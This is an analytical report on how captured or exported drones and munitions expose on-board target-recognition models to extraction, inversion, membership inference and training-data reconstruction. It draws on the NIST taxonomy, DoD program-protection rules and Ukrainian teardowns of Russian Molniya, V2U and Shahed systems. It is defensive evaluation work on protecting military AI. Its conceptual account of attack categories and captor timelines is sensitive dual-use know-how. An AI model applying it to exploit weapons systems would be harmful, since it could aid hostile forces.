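# Model extraction and training-data inference from captured or exported military AI

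## What a fielded recognition model contains and how capture exposes it

A growing number of drones, missiles and loitering munitions (aircraft that circle an area until they find a target, then dive into it) carry a machine-learning model that recognises targets in images from the weapon's own camera. When such a weapon crashes intact, fails to explode, or is sold or lent to another state, whoever ends up with it also has the model. They may copy the model, work out which objects it recognises and, in some cases, learn something about its training images, some of which may be classified. Security researchers call the copying model extraction. They study training-data leakage under several other names, and much of that work developed around commercial online services and medical or personal records.

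A model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its arithmetic operations, and weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that those operations use. Together they determine its behaviour. In a neural network, each training image shifts the weights a little, and the image itself can stay with the developer, so the device doesn't need to store any pictures. Template matching, an older and simpler technique, stores reference pictures of its targets on the device. Popular accounts often describe AI in a way that fits template matching. For example, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drone AI as a computing system that compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand. Anyone who captures a template matcher can read its target library (the object classes it can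 identify and the signature information it uses to identify them) directly from storage. In a neural network, that information is spread over thousands or millions of numbers, and experiments are needed to find out how much of it a captor can recover.

### Why the model is on board

A developer could keep the weights off the weapon by running the model on a remote server and streaming video to it. Jamming is the main reason nobody relies on this in combat. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a success rate of around 10 to 20 percent for drones that depend on manual control and a stable link, and around 70 to 80 percent for drones that navigate autonomously. The report draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers,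 who have an interest in the higher figure, and it notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. It is therefore better evidence that autonomy helps than of how much it helps. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a case from November 2025 in which a Ukrainian drone lost its communications link and still hit a Russian tank that a human had selected.

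The link can fail without any jamming. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, relaying Business Insider, reports that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes break a drone's satellite connection, and an attack requires a steep dive. Delay is also a problem, since a munition diving at 30 metres a second covers 15 metres during half a second of lag. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model theft from phones and other connected devices, reports that civilian products run models on the device for similar reasons, because a model there answers in real time and works offline.

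The drone therefore carries the model's weights, and it runs them on modest hardware. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and can be updated quickly. AI-enhanced drones are still a minority. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones in total.

### One image through the device

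*A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (Perreault, Ahmad and Czuboka, 2023) describes a complete processing chain that Thales, a defence manufacturer, designed for thermal cameras on land vehicles. A munition's chain would differ in detail, but the order of the steps is typical.

1. The sensor delivers a thermal frame, in which warm objects stand out from their surroundings.
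2. A classical algorithm, with no learning in it, subtracts the background and looks for hot spots. If a hot spot shifts slightly over three successive frames, the system treats it as a moving object.
3. Preprocessing cuts a small patch out of the frame around the hot spot and resizes it to the fixed dimensions that the neural network accepts.
4. The network multiplies and adds the patch's pixel values with its weights, layer after layer, and produces a score for each class.
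5. The software turns the scores into a decision: a target of interest or not.
6. The result goes to whoever or whatever acts on it. In the Thales system that is the vehicle's crew; on a munition it may be the guidance software.

The Thales network has about 223,000 weights and takes up about 1 MB. The whole processing chain draws under 6 watts and handles up to 20 frames a second. The team started with a public network trained on ordinary visible-light images, retrained it on public infrared datasets of people and drones, and added vehicle images from the company's own thermal cameras. Only the vehicle images were private, but all of the training data influenced the final weights.

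Developers commonly store each weight as an 8-bit number, a step called quantisation, which saves memory with little loss of accuracy. *Dual-Integrated Low-Latency Single-Lens Infrared Computational Imaging for Object Detection* (2026) reports that an 8-bit version of an infrared detector used less memory and ran faster than a 16-bit version on a chip aboard a commercial drone. In *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026), quantisation shrank a small public detector from 5.22 MB to about 2.5 MB, so that the entire model fitted in the processor's own 8 MB of memory. Whether a model fits there determines where an examiner looks for it, because a larger model has to pass between chips while it runs.

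A captured system contains more than the model's weights. Its software needs the patch dimensions and the scaling of pixel values, both of which reflect the sensor, as well as a threshold for acting and often a list of class names. According to UNIAN, some drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. The captor gets those maps too.

### The example recogniser

Real weapons' specifications are secret, so the worked calculations use a fictional 12-class infrared recogniser on a loitering munition. It has 10 million 8-bit weights, which take up 10 MB. Its developer started with a base model (an already trained, publicly available one) and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset of 40,000 images, of which 6,000 are classified. This approach is realistic. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the CSIS study, describes Ukraine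 retraining publicly available models on its own front-line data and deploying them on a variety of drones.

For each image the example recogniser computes twelve raw scores, z₁ to z₁₂, and converts them into probabilities with the usual formula, known as softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₂))

Suppose a patch showing an armoured vehicle gets a raw score of 6 for the correct class, 3 for a similar vehicle and 0 for each of the other ten classes. The probabilities are then about 0.93, 0.05 and 0.002 for each of the rest. With a threshold of 0.80, the munition reports the first class and passes the vehicle's position to guidance. With a threshold of 0.95, it reports nothing. The network's final layer needs one output per class, twelve in this case, so anyone who obtains the architecture learns the number of classes but not their names.

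The size of the weights sets a rough limit on what they can hold. Ten million bytes shared among 40,000 training images is 250 bytes per image, while one uncompressed 8-bit thermal frame of 640 by 512 pixels needs about 328,000 bytes. The whole model is only as large as about 30 such frames, so it cannot contain a literal copy of its training set. It could still contain a good deal about a few images, and the low average is not reassuring if those few are among the 6,000.

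### White-box and black-box access

White-box access means having the model's weights and architecture. A captor who cannot read the weights still has black-box access, which is limited to supplying images through the device's sensor or input and seeing the results. The outputs may be detailed, such as all twelve probabilities, or just a single label.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference for these terms. It defines "white-box" more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as "gray-box". By these definitions, someone who captures a munition and recovers every weight is still a gray-box attacker. A test report that claims white-box conditions should therefore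 state whether the testers also had the training images.

Much of the published work on black-box attacks assumes a company that hosts the model and answers queries over the internet. That company can cap the number of queries, log them, close a suspicious account and replace the model overnight. The original owner of a captured weapon can do none of this. At the Thales chain's top speed of 20 frames a second, one device could process more than 1.7 million images in a day. Nayan and colleagues list defences that detect extraction attempts or give misleading answers to an attacker who queries the model. Detection is of little use when the owner cannot receive the alert, and a captor who has copied the weights can run the model without the protective code. Retraining the models in the rest of the fleet does not change the captured copy, which the captor can study for years.

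### The five disclosures

The definitions below follow the NIST taxonomy, with two departures that the text after the table explains.

| Disclosure | Definition | What the captor of the example recogniser would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Obtaining a model's weights, or a copy that behaves like it, without the owner's consent | How to build a working 12-class infrared recogniser, which the captor could run, study and adapt |
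| Model inversion | Searching for inputs that a model associates strongly with a class, to learn what that class looks like | The approximate infrared appearance of each class, and from that a guess at which vehicle it is |
| Training-data reconstruction | Recovering particular training examples, exactly or nearly | The content of an actual image, perhaps a classified one, with the vehicle, background and viewing angle it shows |
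| Membership inference | Deciding whether a particular record was in the training set | Whether the developer trained on an image that the captor already holds, for instance from a leaked archive |
| Property inference | Learning a fact about the training set as a whole | That most images of one class come from winter, say, or from a single region |

The term "extraction" causes the most trouble in contracts and test reports. In their main text, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who submits queries to a hosted model, but their glossary covers any attack that obtains details of the architecture or parameters. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, use the narrow sense of copying a model through a limited number of queries. Nayan and colleagues also count reading the model out of files or memory. Only the broad sense is safe for a captured weapon, because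 a supplier could truthfully report that a recogniser resists extraction after testing only queries, even if its weights sat in an ordinary file. An attacker who reads that file gets the weights themselves. According to the NIST taxonomy, researchers have shown that exact extraction through queries is impossible, and that an attacker can at best build a functionally equivalent model, which differs inside but performs similarly.

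The second departure is to treat inversion separately from data reconstruction. Vassilev and colleagues discuss inversion under reconstruction, although they note that it produces images resembling those in the training set and cannot directly recover the training data. Wang and Luan group inversion with membership inference and training-data extraction, as attacks that use a model to learn about its training data. This grouping is reasonable for a privacy regulator, but a military owner could lose a different kind of secret in each case. Inversion could expose a recogniser's target list, which may be secret even if all the training images were unclassified. If the training set included a classified photograph of a vehicle that every army already knows about, reconstruction could expose the photograph and so reveal that somebody was in a position to take it.

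The reach of reconstruction attacks is much less settled than the definition suggests. The NIST taxonomy cites work that rebuilt training examples from the parameters of a two-class neural network, and a later extension to multi-class networks of a simple layered type. It also cites an attack in which the adversary already knows every training example but one, which no captor would. None of these set-ups matches a fine-tuned infrared recogniser with 10 million weights. Membership inference has been tested in more experiments, most of them in black-box settings, and some of the attacks need only the predicted label. However, the captor must already have the image in question.

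### Reading files, analysing the model, inferring its data

Discussions of captured AI tend to conflate three activities that require different skills and different tests. The first is extracting the model from the device. Nayan and colleagues distinguish four ways to do this: through application files, through memory while the model runs, through side channels (physical by-products of computing, such as power use or electromagnetic emission) and through queries. File access can be trivial. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the recognition code in a Russian drone module recovered in 2026 was unencrypted and readable. CSIS, by contrast, describes Ukrainian developers encrypting their on-board software. A test of this stage starts with a complete device and records what was extracted, how long it took and what equipment was used. Anti-tamper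 engineering, which is meant to prevent or delay exploitation of a weapon's critical components, applies at this stage.

Vassilev and colleagues mostly leave out this stage because they treat attacks on the platform a model runs on as conventional cybersecurity. A test plan based only on their taxonomy could miss the easiest way to reach the model.

Analysing a recovered model is a separate exercise. The testers should receive the unencrypted weights, as if every protection had failed, and try to name the twelve classes and describe the sensor. Their answers are scored against the true list. Testing whether training data can be inferred requires different materials: the weights or the running device, plus a set of images of which only some were in the training set. The testers can then compare how many training images they correctly identify with how many other images they mistake for training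 data.

Success or failure at one of these stages predicts little about the others. The strength of the example recogniser's encryption has no bearing on how much the weights reveal once that encryption fails. If a plain text file on the device lists the class names, the captor has the target list without analysing the weights. Training only on unclassified images would remove the 6,000 secrets but leave the twelve classes as easy to identify as before. Because membership inference can work from outputs, a captor may be able to confirm that a particular photograph was in the developer's collection without breaking into the chip.

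## Listing what must stay secret

Before testing anything, an evaluator needs a list of what a captured unit would disclose. The best starting point is a complete munition, ready to launch and with mission data loaded. A unit fresh from the factory has no maps for a real mission and no logs, so an evaluator who works from one will probably leave both off the list. Some entries are files a captor could copy. Others are facts a captor could work out from those files. To list these facts, the evaluator needs the developer's documentation of where the training images came from, because no file on the device records that 6,000 of them were classified.

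For each entry, the evaluator asks who could use it, for what, and for how long. The table gives the answers for the example recogniser. The durations are estimates for an invented system, and in a real programme intelligence and engineering staff would provide them.

| What a captor could learn | Who could use it, and for what | How long it stays useful | Does replacing the model end the harm? |
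|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (10 MB) | An opposing army, to find paint schemes or decoys that fool the model; a manufacturer without infrared data, to build a rival weapon | Decoys: until the fleet runs a different model. Copying: while the twelve vehicles are in service | Partly |
| Reporting threshold (0.80) | Camouflage designers, to see how far they must lower a vehicle's score | Until the next software update | Yes |
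| Class names | An opposing army, to see which vehicles the munition hunts and which it ignores | Several model versions, since a new model usually keeps most of the old classes | Rarely |
| Preprocessing constants (patch size, pixel scaling) | Countermeasure engineers, to estimate the camera's resolution and temperature range | The service life of the camera | No |
| Stored maps | Air defence planners, to see where the munition was due to fly | Days or weeks for the route; longer for what the imagery gives away about the satellite | No |
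| Logs | Artillery crews, to find the launch site | Hours or days; longer for any saved images | No |
| Make-up of the training set | Planners, to choose seasons or terrain in which the recogniser is weak; intelligence staff, to work out where the owner collects images | The weakness: until the owner retrains on wider data. The collection area: indefinitely | Partly |
| Infrared signature of a foreign vehicle | The vehicle's owner, to alter its heat pattern and to learn that somebody measured it | As long as the vehicle is in service | No |
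| Existence of a particular classified image | A counter-intelligence service, to look for the person, aircraft or satellite that obtained it | As long as the source or method is in use | No |

### Secrets that expire and secrets that do not

The threshold is the clearest case of a secret that becomes useless to a captor once the owner changes it. In the earlier example, an armoured vehicle had a raw score of 6 and a probability of 0.93. If the other scores stay the same, camouflage that lowers the raw score to just under 4.8 takes the probability below the threshold of 0.80, and the munition reports nothing. A captor who knows the threshold can design camouflage that lowers the score just enough. If the owner then lowers the threshold to 0.70, the raw score has to fall to about 4.25 and that camouflage stops working, though the munition will also make more false reports.

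Captured weights remain partly useful after the model is replaced. Replacement can spoil decoys tuned to the old model, but a pattern that fools one model often fools another trained on similar data. A captor who wanted a working recogniser still has one. Replacement also helps only in units that receive the new model, and munitions in a distant stockpile or in a foreign customer's hands may run the old one for years.

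A software update does nothing to limit the damage in the last two rows. Suppose the recogniser has learned the heat pattern of a foreign vehicle that has never appeared in public. Once the vehicle's owner finds this out, it can look for the leak. Even if the developer deleted the class from every remaining munition the next day, the damage would be the same.

This distinction affects what a protection has to achieve. Anti-tamper engineering that delays a captor by six months may be enough to protect a threshold that changes every three months. The same delay only postpones the discovery of a collection source, unless the source will have stopped operating by then. An evaluator should therefore write down at least roughly how long each entry must stay secret before anyone discusses how strong the protections need to be.

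### How US programmes decide what to protect

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a formal version of this exercise, in which programmes must identify their critical program information (CPI), the elements of a system whose loss would undermine US military advantage. Randy Woods, then the Pentagon's director for systems security engineering and anti-tamper, explains in his conference slides *Critical Program Information Identification* (2022) that the 2015 definition covers software algorithms and specific hardware on the weapon or on its training or maintenance equipment. For the example recogniser, that could include a simulator or depot test set that holds the same 10 MB file.

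*Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023) describes how engineers identify CPI. They break the system down to the lowest level they can and look for attributes that exceed a set performance threshold. For each element, they assess the "consequence of compromise", which combines the effect on US tactical or strategic advantage with the time and resources needed to regain it. They repeat the review before each acquisition milestone and when the software or hardware changes. Once the design is final, anti-tamper experts review it and report to the programme, which decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

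Woods excludes from CPI waypoints and target locations, system performance, vulnerabilities and weaknesses, and unmodified commercial technology. Sensor data may be classified, but it is not CPI. A 30-hertz infrared camera may need an export licence in some cases but is not CPI by default. Under these rules, most of the table falls outside CPI. The stored maps are operational information, and the seasons in which the recogniser performs badly are a weakness. The fine-tuned weights are the strongest candidate for CPI because they are custom software, but the public base model on its own would not qualify.

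The consequence-of-compromise test also fits weights better than it fits training data. A developer who still has all 40,000 images can recover fairly quickly by training a replacement model. A compromised source may be lost permanently, but the test might never be applied to it, because the images it supplied count as sensor data. An evaluator who copies the programme's CPI list into a test plan would therefore miss the most lasting harm in the table.

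CPI is only one part of what the Pentagon calls program protection. Woods (2022) separates three areas of work:

- **Information protection** covers data on the system and about the programme. Its tools are classification and cybersecurity, and it aims to keep an adversary from collecting the data.
- **Technology protection** covers CPI. It relies on export control and anti-tamper, and it aims to prevent the loss of a technical advantage.
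- **Protection of mission-critical functions** covers components without which the weapon cannot do its job. The main worry is sabotage, such as a fault planted by a supplier, so the work consists largely of supply-chain checks and tests of hardware and software.

The recogniser's weights come under all three areas. Information protection covers the classified images used to train them, technology protection covers the quality of the recognition, and the third area covers the risk of a hidden backdoor. Woods advises programmes to analyse CPI and critical components separately despite the overlap, because a maintenance tool can contain CPI without being critical to a mission, and a critical component may contribute nothing to technical advantage. Engineers rate critical functions from Level I, where failure would end the mission, to Level IV, where it would have a negligible effect. Because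 these levels measure only the effect of failure, a Level I rating is not evidence that a component is secret.

An element can also stop being CPI. Woods lists events that should prompt a programme to reassess an element or remove its designation, including a known compromise, a plan to export the system, a change in its security classification guide and commercial technology catching up. The last could realistically happen to a recogniser built on a public model, since a better public model may appear next year.

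In practice the lists are uneven. Woods (2023) counts more than 100 Pentagon issuances that use the term CPI, with several different definitions. The National Defense Industrial Association, an industry body, complained that identification of CPI was often inaccurate and hard to repeat. It also objected to excessive protection, arguing that money spent guarding old technology can't be spent on new weapons. Contractors have an interest in fewer requirements, but the variety of Pentagon definitions supports the complaint about consistency.

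The U.S. Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) requires protection plans for demonstrations and prototypes as well as for formal acquisition programmes, so even a small, informal drone project may need one. The underlying Pentagon policy requires programmes to manage the risk of exploitation from early research until disposal, and it lists reverse engineering among the threats.

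### Whether weights inherit the classification of their training data

If a developer trains a model on Secret images, the resulting weights may also be Secret. Their classification determines who may handle a munition that contains them, where a unit may store it and whether the owner can sell it.

The most relevant public guidance is the second version of the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), issued in July 2025. The guide "does not delve into classification differences", except to require that AI systems used in missions involving Sensitive Compartmented Information (intelligence under extra access controls) follow existing policies.

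DoD organisations must protect the confidentiality of AI systems and of their input, training and output data. DoD warns that failing to do so could let unauthorised people see a model and how it makes decisions. Records of where the data came from should help officials categorise both the data and the AI system. Categorising means rating the impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and is separate from marking something Secret. Security plans should consider aggregation, the risk that many harmless items become sensitive when combined, and developers should discuss it with classification authorities and data owners. Aggregation could make the example recogniser's 34,000 unclassified images sensitive as a set.

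DoD's instructions on disposal come closest to treating weights as sensitive in their own right. Because AI systems are exposed to large amounts of data, DoD wants them properly sanitised and destroyed when it retires them, and it says this must cover the weights. A munition that lands intact behind enemy lines never goes through that process. DoD also lists model extraction, model inversion, membership inference and physical access as threats to deployed systems. It recommends countermeasures including encryption, scanning and monitoring, but of these only encryption is much use after capture.

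One view is that weights should take the classification of the most sensitive data used to train them. Executive Order 13526, the US order on classified information that DoD cites in the guide, gives this view some support because it treats generating classified information "in new form" as derivative classification, which carries over the original markings. The rule would be simple and require no testing. But it would be expensive, because one Secret image among 40,000 would make every munition in the fleet a Secret item, even if the image had no measurable effect on the weights.

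The opposing view is that a model's classification should depend on what someone can recover from it. The weights are not obviously the same information as the training photographs, and the example recogniser's weights are too small to hold most of the photographs. On this view, a developer could test the model and release it at a lower classification if the test recovered nothing classified. But a test covers only the attacks known at the time, and a captor can keep the weights and wait for better ones. Finding nothing is therefore more reassuring for a secret that will expire in a year than for one that will still matter in twenty.

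### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of generative AI models on classified data. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, the models in use could already answer questions in classified settings, but training on the data would be new and could embed surveillance reports or battlefield assessments in the models. The main source was a US defence official speaking on background, and the Pentagon had not commented by publication.

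The reported safeguards cover where training happens and who can see the data. A copy of the model would be trained in a data centre accredited for classified projects, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the department would first try unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. None of these measures would protect a model after it left the data centre on a weapon. The plan concerns large language models, and nobody has reported that it includes weapons, but the same safeguards would leave a recogniser unprotected once it was deployed on one.

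Critics worry mostly about leaks inside the government. In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warns that staff without the right clearance could get restricted information from a model shared across the department. In German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq who could ask for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond's company sells part of an alternative in which the model looks up documents in a restricted library and never trains on them. That works in an office, but a munition would have to carry its library on board, where a captor could read it directly, much as with the template matchers described earlier.

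The example recogniser produces only twelve scores and cannot answer questions about agents, so compartmented information would leak through reuse of its weights instead. DoD recommends that developers store models in a secure catalogue, where other teams can fine-tune them for new tasks. A team with lower clearance could take the recogniser from the catalogue and unknowingly put weights trained on 6,000 classified images into a cheaper drone or an export product.

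Later announcements concern the use of AI on classified systems, which does not require training on secrets. In May, the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* (2026) reported agreements for such use. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quoted an official who said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' by September. On 7 October, Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported a trial of AI in the classification process itself. The trial could change how officials mark documents, but how they should mark weights is a separate issue.

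Until there is a rule, the cautious assumption for a test plan is that weights carry the highest classification of any training data whose secrets do not expire. For the example recogniser, that means asking the authority that classified the 6,000 images for a written decision before the first test. The evaluator should record the decision beside the weights in the disclosure table, with the evidence for it and the events that would reopen it, such as a new training set, a proposed export or a newly published attack.

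## Describing the captor: time, equipment and number of units

"Testers could not recover the weights" could describe two engineers who gave up after a week with one burnt unit, or a national laboratory that spent a year on thirty working ones. An evaluator therefore has to describe the captor before setting a pass mark. The table lists the assumptions to specify, with cautious settings for the example recogniser. These settings are judgements based on the cases that follow.

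| Assumption | Setting for the example recogniser | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Units recovered | Thirty in the first year, not counting burnt-out wrecks | Testers can afford to destroy some |
| Damage | Airframe broken, computer and storage working | Testers start with working electronics |
| Power | One unit still running when found | Keys and weights may still be in its memory |
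| Erasure of keys and data | Failed or never triggered in at least one unit | Testers receive one unit with everything in place |
| Laboratory | State-run, with foreign partners and its own supply of the same commercial computer | Testers can practise on bought computers first |
| Time | Two years, with progress recorded after one, three, six and twelve months | The result is a date for each secret as well as a yes or no |

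Zeroization is the erasure of keys or data, either on command or when a device detects tampering. Developers tend to rely on it, so the fourth row is the one they are most likely to dispute.

### The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a captor reading a weapon's AI computer comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small attack drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the San Juan Daily Star, describes what Ukrainian investigators concluded from the debris of this and other attacks in the city.

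Officials and experts told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once close, it chose its own aim point, most likely the propane tanks. The drone's computer was a Jetson Orin, a commercial module from the US chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Officials told Kramer that the module was not encrypted. They could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and they examined code that showed which types of target its developers had trained it to attack.

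The investigators got the stored maps and at least part of the target list by reading files. Kramer does not report whether they copied the network's weights. The newspaper had published the story by 24 August, so reading the fatal drone's module took at most seven weeks. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, though, and may already have known where to look.

Outsiders have confirmed only the hardware. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly identified the chip in a recovered Molniya. Ukrainian officials later showed New York Times reporters the debris of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the module in each was a Jetson Orin. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear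 in the Times article. Ukrainian officials are the only source for the claims about the lack of encryption, the terrain images and the target code, and they chose what to show the reporters.

The claim that the drones chose their own targets is partly an inference. They had cameras but no antennas, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Three days before the strike, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that Russia was using this version of the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia in large numbers.

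Accounts differ on how many modules the investigators could read. Kramer mentions one, as does The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from this attack and from intact test drones all lacked encryption. Both outlets were retelling Kramer's story, so one is the safer reading. One unencrypted module could be an oversight on an experimental drone, while several would suggest that the developers never encrypted any. The number matters less for the damage, because drones running the same version presumably look for the same objects, so one readable module is enough to reveal the target list for all of them. The terrain images reveal only that drone's route.

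One of Kramer's sources, the drone expert Vadym Kushnikov, described the drone as "trained in virtual reality", though Kramer does not give the basis for the remark. If it is correct, some or all of the training images were simulated, and a captor who reconstructed the simulated ones would learn little about Russian intelligence collection.

### Finds in three other weapons

Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson Orin modules in at least three other Russian weapons. The published accounts mainly describe the parts, and none mentions anyone reading out a model.

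The V2U is a loitering munition that Russia first used in combat in February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence service published its analysis of the drone that June. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone carries a 128 GB drive that may hold terrain images. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), the service only assumed that the drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs. Investigators who had read the drive would have known how the drone navigated, so they may have been unable to read it or may have preferred not to reveal that they had.

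Accounts of the V2U also conflict on whether a person can fly it. The 2025 teardown found a modem for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could steer by video. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found no components for operator control. Both could be right, because Russia changed the design over time, so a laboratory that generalised from one unit could be wrong about another. Test plans should therefore specify which versions the captor holds as well as how many units.

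The Shahed MS001 is closest to the example recogniser because it has an infrared camera. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reported that Ukrainian forces shot one down in June 2025 and intelligence staff dismantled it that month. The staff said its Nvidia module let the drone compare camera images with models loaded on board and select targets automatically. The article does not explain whether they learned this from the software or inferred it from the parts.

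The evidence is weakest for the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) quotes the intelligence service as saying only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Tom's Hardware) concludes from the markings that the module is probably a Jetson Orin NX with a chip packaged in March 2025. It infers from what such a module can do that it may recognise images for the missile's final approach.

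These cases show that a captor can identify a commercial computer within weeks. They are weak evidence of how often a captor can read one, because an intelligence service has good reasons to keep a success secret.

### Undamaged units and repeated attempts

Captors do obtain whole weapons, sometimes because of trivial mistakes. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone with automatic final guidance that Ukrainian jamming brought down in the Kherson region before it had locked onto a target. Its operator had forgotten to arm the board that should have blown it up when it fell. In 2025 a jet-powered Geran-3, one of Russia's versions of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, ran out of fuel and landed in sand without detonating. It is now in a Ukrainian defence ministry laboratory, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution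 where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026). Some of the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia also failed to explode. Planners who assume that zeroization always works need a reason to think it would be more reliable than these fuzes.

The number of units a captor can collect depends on how heavily the other army uses the weapon. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day, or 900 to 1,500 in thirty days. If one in a hundred came down with a working computer, an illustrative assumption, Ukraine would have collected 9 to 15 a month. The thirty a year set for the example recogniser is low by comparison.

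Quantity matters because an attack on a protected chip may work only occasionally and may ruin the chip when it fails. Suppose each attempt has probability p of success, each uses up one unit, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success with n units is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each unit gives a captor one attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, a captor with ten units has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a captor with thirty has a 96 percent chance. Testers who receive three units have a 27 percent chance of finding the same weakness, so they would probably report that the protection held. Testers should record the number of attempts as well as the outcome, and estimate the chance of success per attempt wherever they can. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not quite true in practice. More units do not help if a protection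 defeats every attempt for the same reason, while a laboratory that learns from its failures improves its odds each time.

If a military system uses commercial parts, a captor can buy the same parts to practise on and save the captured units until the method works. Nvidia told the New York Times that its Jetson modules are widely available through resellers. A custom chip removes this option but costs the developer more.

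### A captor's laboratory at work

The only figures here for how long exploitation takes come from the Kyiv Independent's visit to the defence ministry laboratory. Staff, who spoke anonymously, document a recovered drone's basic features, dismantle it, trace the parts to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. They estimated that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can introduce further changes after two or three. Fully reconstructing a Russian technology can take months or years.

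Some of the delay comes from the laboratory's lack of specialised equipment and expertise. Even with help from foreign partners, staff find some components nearly impossible to decipher without the manufacturer's confidential information. Russian engineers also scratch the markings off chips. A researcher said that this doesn't prevent identification, but it can turn a glance at a label into an investigation that requires scarce equipment. Staff had found a small magnetic sensor in a Geran a week or two before the visit and suspected that it was for navigation, but they were not yet certain.

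An evaluator whose weapons might fall into Russian hands should treat these times as upper estimates. The Ukrainian researchers believe that Russia has similar institutions that are several times larger and have more resources. A lawful foreign owner is in an even better position because it has working units and no need to hurry.

### Comparing the captor's time with the owner's

For a secret that expires, a protection is sufficient if

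T_read + T_counter > T_replace

T_read is the time from capture until the captor has the information in usable form, and T_counter is the additional time until a working countermeasure is in the field. T_replace is the time from capture until the last unit with the old model leaves service. A cautious evaluator assumes that the captor gets a unit on the first day of deployment, and uses the shortest plausible times for the captor and the longest for the owner.

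By the laboratory's figures, a countermeasure takes four to six months and a replacement comes after two to three. Even if the module is unencrypted and T_read is zero, the secret passes with a margin of one to four months. On this reckoning, Russia could leave its modules unencrypted and still stay ahead.

The inequality also means that reading must take longer than T_replace − T_counter. The next table applies this to several situations, with times in months.

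| Situation | Countermeasure | Replacement | Reading must take longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's figures | 4 | 3 | 0 (already passes) |
| New version appears after 3 months and needs 6 more to spread | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Owner replaces the model once a year | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Replacement after 3 months, countermeasure in two weeks | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Yearly replacement, countermeasure in two weeks | 0.5 | 12 | 11.5 |
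| Secret that does not expire | Any | Never | No length of time is enough |

The first row is too optimistic for a recogniser. The laboratory's figures mainly concern hardware, such as engines, antennas and navigation sensors, and the two or three months measure how soon Russia can introduce a change, not when the last old drone flies. Jet engines and mesh modems, which let drones relay video and control signals to one another, appeared in a single recovered aircraft in 2025 and in large numbers about half a year later. The second row is based on this pattern. New software could spread faster because it needs no new factory line, though not to distant stockpiles.

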